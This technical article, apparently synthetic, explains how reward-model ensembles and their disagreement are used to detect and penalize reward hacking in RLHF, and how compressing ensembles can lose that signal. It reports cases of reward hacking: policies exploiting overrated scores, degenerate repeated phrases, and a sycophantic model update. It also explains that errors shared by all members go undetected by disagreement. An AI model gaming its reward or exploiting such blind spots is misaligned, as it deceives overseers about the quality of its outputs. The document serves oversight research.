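# Compressing model ensembles while keeping the uncertainty estimates used in AI oversight

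## Ensembles, reward models and two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models, called members, that developers train for the same task and then use together, usually by averaging their outputs. The average is typically more accurate than a single member. The spread of the outputs around the average is also informative, because members mostly agree when the training data determined the answer and often differ when it did not. Researchers call this spread the ensemble's disagreement on an input, and usually measure it as a variance or a standard deviation.

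In AI oversight, the members of an ensemble are often reward models, which score a language model's responses in place of human judges, who could never read them all. Disagreement among reward models can mark a score as doubtful while a language model is training to raise it, and can show that incoming text no longer resembles the training data. Running several large networks on every response takes a lot of computation, so researchers compress ensembles into a single network or replace them with something that needs less. A compressed model can keep the ensemble's average answer but lose the disagreement that would have warned of these problems.

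### Where the members' differences come from

Two training runs of the same network on the same data give two different models, because the weights start from random values and the examples arrive in random order. A deep ensemble relies only on this randomness to make its members differ, training one architecture on one data set with several random seeds. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) mentions two other ways to make members differ. Developers can vary the architecture, or they can use the bootstrap, which gives each member its own resampled version of the training data.

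Resampling the training data seems to add less variety to an ensemble than changing the seeds. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained ensembles on resampled versions of four data sets (three of images, one of news articles) and split the resulting uncertainty into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. The data part was roughly 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed part. For classifiers like these, an ensemble that varies only its seeds captures most of the uncertainty that a full bootstrap would.

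Developers rarely train reward models from random weights. They take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with a new one that outputs a single number, and fine-tune it, so the members of an ensemble may start out identical except for that last layer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built five members this way, which differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. They gave every member the full data set because training on less made each model worse. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, added a bootstrap, in which each human comparison had an even chance of counting double or not at all for each member. They still suspected that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model stay too similar to give good uncertainty estimates.

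Pretraining each model separately is a remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data that resembled their training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the mid-sized models averaged 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. The human comparisons used for training did not settle which summary was best, and no single model's accuracy would have revealed this.

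### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data itself and is not a reason to distrust a model. Coste and colleagues note that human annotators who compare the same two responses typically agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time. If raters really are evenly split on a pair, 0.5 is the correct prediction, and collecting more comparisons would not change it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more training data in the relevant region would reduce it. It is the more important kind for oversight, because a confident-looking score may be wrong where epistemic uncertainty is high.

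An ensemble lets one separate the two with a little information theory. Suppose the task is to predict which of two responses, A or B, a person would prefer, and member $m$ outputs a probability $p_m$ that it is A. The entropy of such a prediction,

$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

measures how undecided it is, in units known as nats: 0 for a certain prediction, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for an even split. With $M$ members,

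$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The expected data uncertainty is the average of the members' entropies, and it estimates the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the difference between the two, and it estimates the epistemic part. It measures how much one would learn about the predicted answer by finding out which member made the prediction, and it is zero when all members output the same probability.

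An ensemble's averaged prediction does not show whether its members agree. For example, the average can be 0.5 on two pairs of responses for different reasons. On the first pair, every member outputs 0.5. Total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, each member's own entropy is also 0.69, and the mutual information is 0 because the members agree. On the second pair, half the members output 0.99 and half output 0.01. Total uncertainty is again 0.69 nats, but each member's own entropy is only about 0.06. The remaining 0.64 or so is mutual information, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic.

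The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this decomposition as standard for choosing which data to label, withholding doubtful predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports objections to it, including that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance. It splits the variance instead, which avoids that problem. In the example, the total variance is 0.25 on both pairs. All of it comes from the randomness of a 50/50 outcome when every member outputs 0.5, but about 0.24 of it is variance between members when they disagree.

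A small ensemble also limits the uncertainty estimates it can produce. If five members are each completely certain, the averaged probability can only be a multiple of one fifth, and the mutual information can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.67 nats. For a value in between, at least one member has to be less than certain, which also raises the expected data uncertainty. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that this constraint couples the two quantities whenever the expected data uncertainty is below $\ln 2/N$ for $N$ members, or about 0.14 nats for five. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers of 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of the total uncertainty shrank as the classifiers grew, to around 20 percent in the largest, while adding members raised it. A low mutual information may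 therefore reflect a small ensemble of confident networks as much as real knowledge, and comparing it across ensembles of different sizes is risky.

### From human comparisons to scores

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each training example holds a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that a person preferred and a response $y^-$ that the person rejected. The network gives every response a single number $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons, turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

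$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 4.6 means a 99 percent chance. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, points out that the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for noisy human choices through $\sigma$ and treats the reward itself as a fixed function. On that assumption, the reward scores contain no aleatoric uncertainty, so any spread among the ensemble members' scores counts as epistemic. Some researchers instead assume that the reward is noisy too, and train a model to output a mean and a variance. A single ordinary reward model outputs only a score, so it gives no estimate of either kind of uncertainty.

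The ensemble members' raw scores are not directly comparable. Only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt changes nothing in training. The constant can differ between prompts and between members. Suppose one member scores two responses 1.0 and 0.2, and another scores them 8.0 and 7.2. Both imply the same 69 percent preference for the first response, but their scores for each response are 7 points apart, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A rule that takes the lowest score in the ensemble would always use the first member's.

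Eisenstein and colleagues remove this freedom by adding a small multiple of $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$ to the training loss, which pushes the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. In the example, both members' scores would move towards 0.4 and −0.4, and the spurious disagreement would vanish. *RewardUQ* calls this centring a "crucial practical step" that is often overlooked.

Putting each member on a common scale over the whole data set does not have the same effect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the expected squared disagreement on a prompt is the sum of a term from the members' offsets and a term from their errors on individual responses, and that global rescaling may not remove the offset term. Offsets are harmless when one averages the members to choose among responses to a single prompt, because the average offset raises every candidate's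 score equally. They matter when one uses the spread or compares scores across prompts, because a prompt can then look uncertain merely because the members put their zero in different places. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as labels for factual accuracy, do not have this problem.

### Optimizing against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model, the policy. Its usual objective is

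$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the original, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution: the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then renormalizes. One extra point of reward thus makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals if $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula applies just as well to a point that the reward model awarded by mistake.

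Best-of-n is a simpler method that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It samples $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which grows slowly with $n$. This bound is about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 8.4 for 12,500, the most that Coste and colleagues used.

Both methods search for high-scoring responses, so they also find responses that the reward model overrates. The result is reward hacking, or overoptimization, in which the proxy reward (the model's score) keeps rising while the true reward (the quality the score is meant to measure) stalls or falls. Many experimenters estimate the true reward with a larger "gold" reward model instead of human judges. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to check proxies with at most 1.3 billion.

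Over-optimization can have crude effects. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one policy for clinical counselling and another for story writing. As the counselling policy's reward climbed, its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, and the share of its replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. By the end of training, nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that validated almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, treats this as over-optimization and notes that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

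For mathematics and code, developers now mostly reward results that a program can check, such as a correct answer or a passed test. Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models are still valuable for open-ended work, where no such check exists and a written rubric covers only what its writers thought of.

### What disagreement is for, and what it costs

Disagreement among an ensemble's members has two main uses in oversight. In conservative optimization, developers lower the reward wherever the members disagree, so that the policy gains less from responses with uncertain scores. In drift detection, they track disagreement over time to detect when inputs have moved away from the training data. Both uses apply in RLHF because the policy itself causes drift. As it changes, it produces responses unlike those the reward model trained on, which is the central argument of *Uncertainty-Aware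 Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026). *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) likewise treats disagreement as a proxy for unfamiliar inputs, and measures it with three bootstrapped reward models of 1.7 billion parameters each.

Ensembles commonly have three or five members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71 percent. More members would reduce this error, but even five need much more memory and computation than one. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes 14 gigabytes of memory, so five take about 70, excluding working memory. Every response also needs five forward passes (runs through a network) instead of one. A training run the size of those by Baldo and colleagues, with 512 responses per step for 200 steps, would need 512,000 passes instead of 102,400.

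Coste and colleagues consider fine-tuning several copies of a model relatively inexpensive, which is true compared with pretraining a larger reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* calls the overhead of an ensemble prohibitive for large models in online RLHF, where responses must be scored throughout training. Pretraining each member separately takes even more compute, because pretraining is the most compute-intensive stage of training. An obvious way to save compute is to train one network to reproduce the ensemble's average, but that network would learn the same target, 0.5, for both response pairs in the earlier example.

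## Lowering the reward where the ensemble disagrees

The algorithm that trains the policy takes one reward per response, so researchers who use an ensemble must combine its members' scores into one. Averaging the scores discards the disagreement. To discourage responses on which the members disagree, researchers need a rule that lowers the reward when the scores differ, and the rule they choose determines what a compressed substitute for the ensemble has to reproduce.

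### One training step

Many of the experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights in small increments. At each step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. Each of the $M$ ensemble members scores every response given its prompt, and a fixed rule combines the scores $r_1,\dots,r_M$ for a response into one effective reward $\tilde r$. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, which for a single response is $\beta\ln[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, from $\tilde r$ and adjusts the weights so that responses with a higher result than expected become more likely. The updated policy then generates the next batch. The members stay fixed throughout, and the combining rule is the only difference from RLHF with a single reward model. Best-of-n uses the same rule to compute $\tilde r$, then selects the response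 with the highest value without updating the policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt. It standardizes each response's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* points out that this treats reliable and unreliable rewards alike. Before standardizing, developers can deduct an amount from each reward based on how much the ensemble disagrees about it, but only differences between the deductions within a group matter. If every response loses the same amount, the group's mean falls by that amount too, so the standardized rewards stay the same.

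### The mean, the minimum and a penalty on the variance

Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

$$\tilde r_{\text{mean}}=\bar r=\frac1M\sum_m r_m,\qquad \tilde r_{\text{min}}=\min_m r_m,\qquad \tilde r_{\text{var}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1M\sum_m (r_m-\bar r)^2 .$$

The mean is not conservative, because if one of five members overrates a response by 5 points, the mean still rises by 1 point, and the policy can exploit that increase. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason why averaging still helps. If a reward model is close to the true reward on the starting model's responses, the gains from optimizing it carry over to the true reward, and the average over several training runs converges as the number of runs grows. But averaging does not remove an error common to all the runs, however many there are.

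If the reward is the lowest score in the ensemble, a policy is over-rewarded for a response only when every member overrates it. This rule has no setting to tune, but it ignores all the other scores, and adding members can only lower the reward. It also requires all members' scores to have the same zero point.

The variance penalty uses every score, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its strength. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the variance quadruples, so $\lambda$ has to halve to keep the penalty in proportion to the scores.

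Any conservative rule will also lower the reward for some good responses. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes pessimism as accepting more underestimation in exchange for less overestimation. This can be a good trade because optimization makes a policy produce overrated responses more and more often, whereas an underrated response is only a missed opportunity. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that pessimistic selection can beat ordinary best-of-n.

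### One formula for all three

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single formula. Imagine an adversary who may change how much each member counts. The weights start at $1/M$ each, and the adversary picks new weights $q_m$ that make the weighted average as low as possible, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones:

$$\tilde r=\min_{q}\Big\{\sum_m q_m r_m+\beta\sum_m q_m\ln(Mq_m)\Big\},\qquad \sum_m q_m=1 .$$

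At the minimum, $r_m+\beta(\ln(Mq_m)+1)$ has the same value for every member, which means that $q_m$ is proportional to $e^{-r_m/\beta}$. Low scores gain weight and high scores lose it. Substituting these weights into the expression cancels the terms in $r_m$ and leaves

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_m e^{-r_m/\beta}\Big)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

which is the entropic risk measure of mathematical finance.

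If $\beta$ is very large, changing the weights costs too much, so they stay equal and the result is the mean. If $\beta$ approaches 0, changing them is nearly free and all the weight moves to the lowest score. One can check this by taking the lowest score out of the sum:

$$\tilde r=r_{\min}-\beta\ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_m e^{-(r_m-r_{\min})/\beta}\Big).$$

The sum tends to the number of members tied for the lowest score, so the logarithm stays finite and multiplying it by $\beta$ takes the correction to 0. *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) proves the same limit for ensembles outside RLHF.

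The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$:

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\dots$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores, and $\kappa_3$, the third central moment, measures how lopsided they are. For a Gaussian distribution, every term after the second is zero, so the variance penalty is exact, with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions, it leaves out the later terms. Hahami and colleagues also use the KL coefficient of the policy objective as the adversary's penalty coefficient, but they say this is for simplicity and the two need not be equal.

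Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. They obtain it by treating the reward as unknown and averaging over it in a Bayesian calculation. The best policy multiplies a response's original probability by a factor $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. If only member $m$'s score were used, this factor would be $e^{r_m/\beta}$. The optimistic formula takes the arithmetic mean of the members' factors, averaging the scores takes their geometric mean, and the pessimistic formula takes their harmonic mean, which a few small values can lower substantially.

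### A worked example

Suppose eight of ten members score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the population variance is 1.44.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/($2\beta$) | Weight on the two low members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 83% |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 | over 99.9% |

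Every member scores a second response at 1.0. The policy favors the first response under the mean, but with $\beta=1$ it favors the second under both the exact formula and the truncation.

The truncation can lower the reward too little or too much. At $\beta=1$ it lowers it too little, because the scores are skewed towards the low side and the variance does not capture this skew. At $\beta=0.25$ it gives −1.48, which is below every member's score, so no reweighting of the members could produce it. The truncation falls below every member's score for any $\beta$ under 0.3, whereas the exact formula never falls below the lowest member's score.

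Hahami and colleagues still recommend the truncation for ensembles of the usual size, because a few members give poor estimates of the higher terms. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent, so a penalty of 0.72, the size it has here at $\beta=1$, would have a standard error of about 0.51. And because the policy is optimized for high $\tilde r$, it will tend to produce responses on which the five members happen to agree more than a larger ensemble would.

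### What happened when Coste and colleagues tried it

The 2023 experiment by Coste and colleagues used models that are tiny by present standards. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each of the five reward models in the main runs had 44 million. A fine-tuned copy of the policy's base model generated the training data by writing two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the response that scored higher on the 7-billion-parameter gold model was labeled as preferred. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

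For best-of-n, they sampled up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Sampling and scoring took about 700 GPU-hours. All three rules ended with a higher gold score than single reward models did on average, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimization, with the gold score peaking and then declining. The gold score did not decline with the minimum or with the variance penalty at $\lambda=0.5$.

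Over-optimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the researchers needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. The variance penalty seems to have worked by limiting the policy's drift towards responses on which the ensemble members disagreed. With noisy labels, the ensemble's variance on the policy's responses grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20 percent when it trained with a variance penalty of $\lambda=0.1$.

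Coste and colleagues also had the gold model compare each method's final responses with those obtained from single reward models. For the noisy labels, these win rates partly show how much of the benefit came from penalizing disagreement and how much from averaging. In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models, the mean won 57.8 percent of comparisons and the variance penalty 58.2 percent, which is no real difference. The gap was much wider with PPO. The mean won 50.8 percent and the penalty 59.0 percent for reward models of 7 million parameters, and 56.2 against 63.1 percent for those of 1.3 billion, with standard deviations of a little over 3 points. A compressed model that kept only the average would have preserved most of the benefit in best-of-n, but lost half or more of it in PPO.

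Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member added little. Choosing a single good reward model instead would have been hard, because validation loss did not predict which models would lead to over-optimization. The model with the highest loss did not lead to it, while some with lower losses did.

The setting was favourable because the same gold model was used to label the data and evaluate the results. The label noise was also random, so the data contained no systematic bias that human raters might share. Eisenstein and colleagues, working at the same time with more varied ensembles, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

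The penalty that worked was also far smaller than the one theory prescribes. For a KL coefficient of 0.01, the rule $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ gives 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used. In the example with ten members, a $\lambda$ of 50 would subtract 72 points from the mean of 1.4, whereas the exact formula would lower it only to −0.98, practically the minimum. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for variances that do not match the real uncertainty. If so, a $\lambda$ that suits one ensemble might not suit another ensemble or a compressed copy of the first.

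### Charging more for moving towards uncertain responses

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the average score as it is and vary the price of moving instead. For each response their version of PPO maximizes

$$\bar r(x,y)-s^2(x,y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where the ensemble's variance $s^2$ replaces the constant $\beta$. If the members agree on a response, the policy can make it much more likely at little cost. If they disagree, the same change costs more. With equal variances everywhere, the method would be an ordinary KL penalty.

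They trained 80 policies this way and another 80 with standard PPO, all from the small language model GPT-2, using ten reward models of 2 billion parameters each. A larger reward model supplied the true reward. Training left 29 percent of the standard policies worse than the starting model, compared with 5 percent of the variance-aware ones. The average true reward was statistically the same, at 0.31 for the standard policies and 0.34 for the variance-aware ones, so the method made bad outcomes rarer without improving the average. Some of this reduction may come simply from penalizing change more heavily. The standard runs used a constant coefficient of 1, so the variance-aware runs had a larger penalty for any change wherever the variance exceeded 1.

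In further runs, the researchers prompted a large language model to give an interval instead of a score, and to make it wider where people would probably disagree. They drew the training reward at random from this interval and took its midpoint as the true reward. The uncertainty estimates were therefore correct by construction, and they described disagreement between people, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The benefit still varied greatly between pairings of policy and scorer. The method cut the share of policies that ended up worse than their starting point from 36 to 7 percent in one pairing, but only from 48 to 41 percent in another. It also helped less when a narrower scale made the uncertainties more alike. The standard policies' results were 4.5 times as variable as the variance-aware policies' results on a scale of 1–100, but only 1.8 times as variable on a scale of 1–10.

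The same three researchers give a theoretical argument in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024). They define risk as the probability that the new policy is no better than the old one under the true reward, and assume that the reward model's errors are Gaussian. They prove that, for small changes, the safest way to limit the policy's movement is to weight it by the covariance matrix of those errors. They also give a toy problem with three possible responses, where the worst one has the highest and least certain estimate. Ignoring the variances there leaves a 39 percent chance of doing worse than a uniform choice, and using them cuts this to 0.15 percent. The theorem requires the full matrix, including the correlations between errors on different responses, which a network that outputs one variance per response leaves out.

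### Pessimism in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best policy for a reward $r$ multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ shows that a policy's probabilities imply the reward $\beta\ln[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to predict people's choices.

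*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) repeats the derivation with a reward from which it has already subtracted an uncertainty $u(x,y)$. The probability of the human choice becomes

$$\sigma\big(g+u(x,y^+)-u(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $g$ is the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. The size of each update is proportional to one minus this probability. At $g=0$ with equal uncertainties, that is 0.5. If the preferred response is more uncertain by 1, it falls to 0.27 and the policy learns less from the pair. If the rejected response is more uncertain by 1, it rises to 0.73, and the policy moves away from that response faster. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had derived the same margin and pointed to a five-member ensemble as a source for $u$. A weakness of the margin is that it vanishes when both responses are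 equally uncertain, however large the uncertainty. The 2024 paper therefore also studies a version that adds the two uncertainties instead of subtracting them.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring explicit reward models back into DPO. They train the policy so that its implied reward gaps match a reward model's gaps. With a set of reward models, they look for the policy that improves most on the starting model according to the least favourable member. They apply this minimum to the policy's average performance, whereas Coste and colleagues took it for each response separately. Measuring improvement over the starting model also cancels any constant offset between members. A set that is too small may contain no good approximation of the true reward, but if the set is too broad, at least one member will score any change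 as worse than the starting model, and the policy will barely move.

To get ensemble members that differ in a relevant way, Fisch and colleagues relabelled all the preference pairs with an "oracle" reward model. They then drew five subsets, in which the longer summary was preferred in 20, 40, 50, 60 or 80 percent of pairs, and trained one reward model on each. When the policy's training data had a length bias, distillation, particularly in its pessimistic forms, did better than DPO. When the data was unbiased, the methods performed about equally. The reward models can score all the training data once in advance, and the finished policy runs without them.

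*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses the policies themselves as the ensemble. The method splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each, as a small set of extra weights on a common model. A response then gets the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, apart from a correction for offsets and a rescaling. Because the rescaling can't be computed over all possible responses, the method draws responses from one policy until it accepts one. It accepts each response with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives it, divided by the probability given by the policy that drew it. Prompts on which the policies disagree therefore take longer to answer. Ignoring the correction, the method needs two draws on average if the policies'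 distributions overlap by half, and ten if they overlap by a tenth.

A faster variant takes the minimum token by token. Its responses beat the original model's 76.1 percent of the time for Llama with 8 billion parameters and 87.2 percent for Mistral with 7 billion, compared with 70.7 and 82.8 percent for the better of two rival pessimistic methods. Ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs and then declined sharply. Two or three policies were enough, and using more gave worse results on the 7-billion-parameter models because each policy learned from less data. Splitting the data limits the computation needed for training, but the method does not produce a single network, so all the policies have to run whenever a user asks for a response.

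### What a compressed substitute has to reproduce

A network that has learned only an ensemble's average provides no variance to subtract, so training a policy against it amounts to using the mean rule. The simplest remedy is to train the network to predict the effective reward $\tilde r$, which already includes the deduction. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single conservative score can be useful, although theirs is built without an ensemble. They repeatedly pick the best of $n$ responses according to the current reward model, then train the model to score those picks lower relative to a reference policy's responses while still predicting the human preferences in the data. On a summarization task, best-of-$n$ with this model won 39.2 percent of comparisons with human-written summaries, up from 32.0 percent with the ordinary reward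 model. PPO also worked well with this model without a KL penalty.

Developers cannot tell from this single score whether the ensemble's average reward for a response is low or its members disagree. They also cannot change $\lambda$ without retraining the network, or use the score to watch for drift. To do these things, they need the network to output the average and the spread separately.

Some errors in the spread do more harm than others. If the network overstates the variance by the same amount for all responses to a prompt, the differences between their rewards don't change. If its variance estimates are all half the true value, doubling $\lambda$ corrects them. Errors that vary in other ways between responses to the same prompt are harmful, so a low average error over a whole data set does not guarantee a useful penalty.

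Offsets between the members' scores make this harder. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, ten identically trained reward models scored pairs of responses on a scale from 1 to 20. On safety prompts, the median variance of their scores for the better response was 5.14, but the median variance of the gap between the two responses' scores was only 0.85. On reasoning prompts, the figures were 4.44 and 0.01. A network trained to reproduce the raw variances of such an ensemble would mostly learn the variance due to offsets, so each member's scores need centring first.

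A network that outputs only a mean and a variance does not provide enough information to compute the minimum or the exact entropic formula. Suppose five members score a response at 2.6 and five at 0.2. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44, as in the earlier example, so the variance penalty is the same. But the minimum rises from −1 to 0.2, and the result of the exact formula at $\beta=0.25$ rises from −0.60 to 0.37.

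The spread also has to be right on responses that the policy generates after the network is trained, and the policy will favour those with high rewards. Wherever the network understates the ensemble's variance, the policy receives a higher reward than it would from the ensemble itself. In the example with eight members at 2 and two at −1, if $\beta=0.25$ and the network predicts a variance of 0.72 instead of 1.44, the penalized reward rises from −1.48 to −0.04. The best policy then makes the response about 300 times as likely, relative to other responses, as it would with the correct variance.

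## Which errors disagreement can and cannot reveal

Penalizing disagreement among ensemble members protects against overrated responses only if the members tend to disagree where their average is wrong. They cannot disagree about an error they all make. Afrin and Shihab calculate how much of an ensemble's error goes undetected for this reason, and how far a search for high scores can exploit that error.

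### Shared and individual error

Take one prompt and an ensemble of $J$ members whose scores have a common scale and zero point. Member $j$ gives a response the score $r_j=q+e_j$, where $q$ is the response's true quality and $e_j$ is the member's error. The error has a shared part $c$, which is the same for every member, and an individual part $u_j$:

$$e_j=c+u_j .$$

Both parts vary from response to response with mean zero, and they are independent of each other. The individual parts are also independent across members, and each has variance $\mathrm{Var}(u)$.

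The error of the average score is $\bar e=c+\bar u$. Averaging divides the variance of the individual parts by $J$ but leaves the shared part as it was:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

In the disagreement, the shared part cancels. A member's distance from the average is $r_j-\bar r=u_j-\bar u$, which contains neither $q$ nor $c$. The expected square of this distance is $\mathrm{Var}(u)(1-1/J)$, so the variance $D$ of the members' scores has the expected value

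$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

For five members, each with a total error variance of 1, the formulas give:

| $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ | $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The last two columns always add up to a single member's error variance. So if single members stay equally accurate, disagreement falls by as much as the average's error variance rises. When the shared part grows from 50 to 95 percent of the variance, the average is barely more accurate than one member, while a variance penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02.

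Disagreement is still informative when the size of the errors differs between kinds of responses. If all errors are twice as large on unfamiliar responses and the shared fraction stays the same, both the average's error variance and the disagreement quadruple. But among responses with the same error variances, disagreement may not help identify which ones the ensemble overrates. For Gaussian errors, the disagreement $D$ is statistically independent of the average's error $\bar e$, so the most overrated of these responses has no more disagreement on average than any other.

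Selecting responses for a high average score also favours shared errors. When the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5, the shared error accounts for half of each member's error variance but 83 percent of the average's. If the ensemble overrates a response by 1.2 points, the expected shared error is 1 point.

### Why members err together

Not every flaw in the training data leads to a shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* describes a case in which raters compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. The data then does not determine whether a helpful answer should score higher than a refusal. Ensemble members may rank the two differently, and their disagreement would expose the gap. If raters instead preferred longer answers regardless of quality, every member would learn the same bias.

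Members can also err together on unbiased data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region and has almost no noise there. Regularization, which discourages networks from fitting abrupt changes, kept the members from following the oscillations. Because the members made similar errors, the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low in that region, and the misfit inflated the aleatoric estimate instead. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that such methods capture how much predictions vary between training runs but miss systematic bias.

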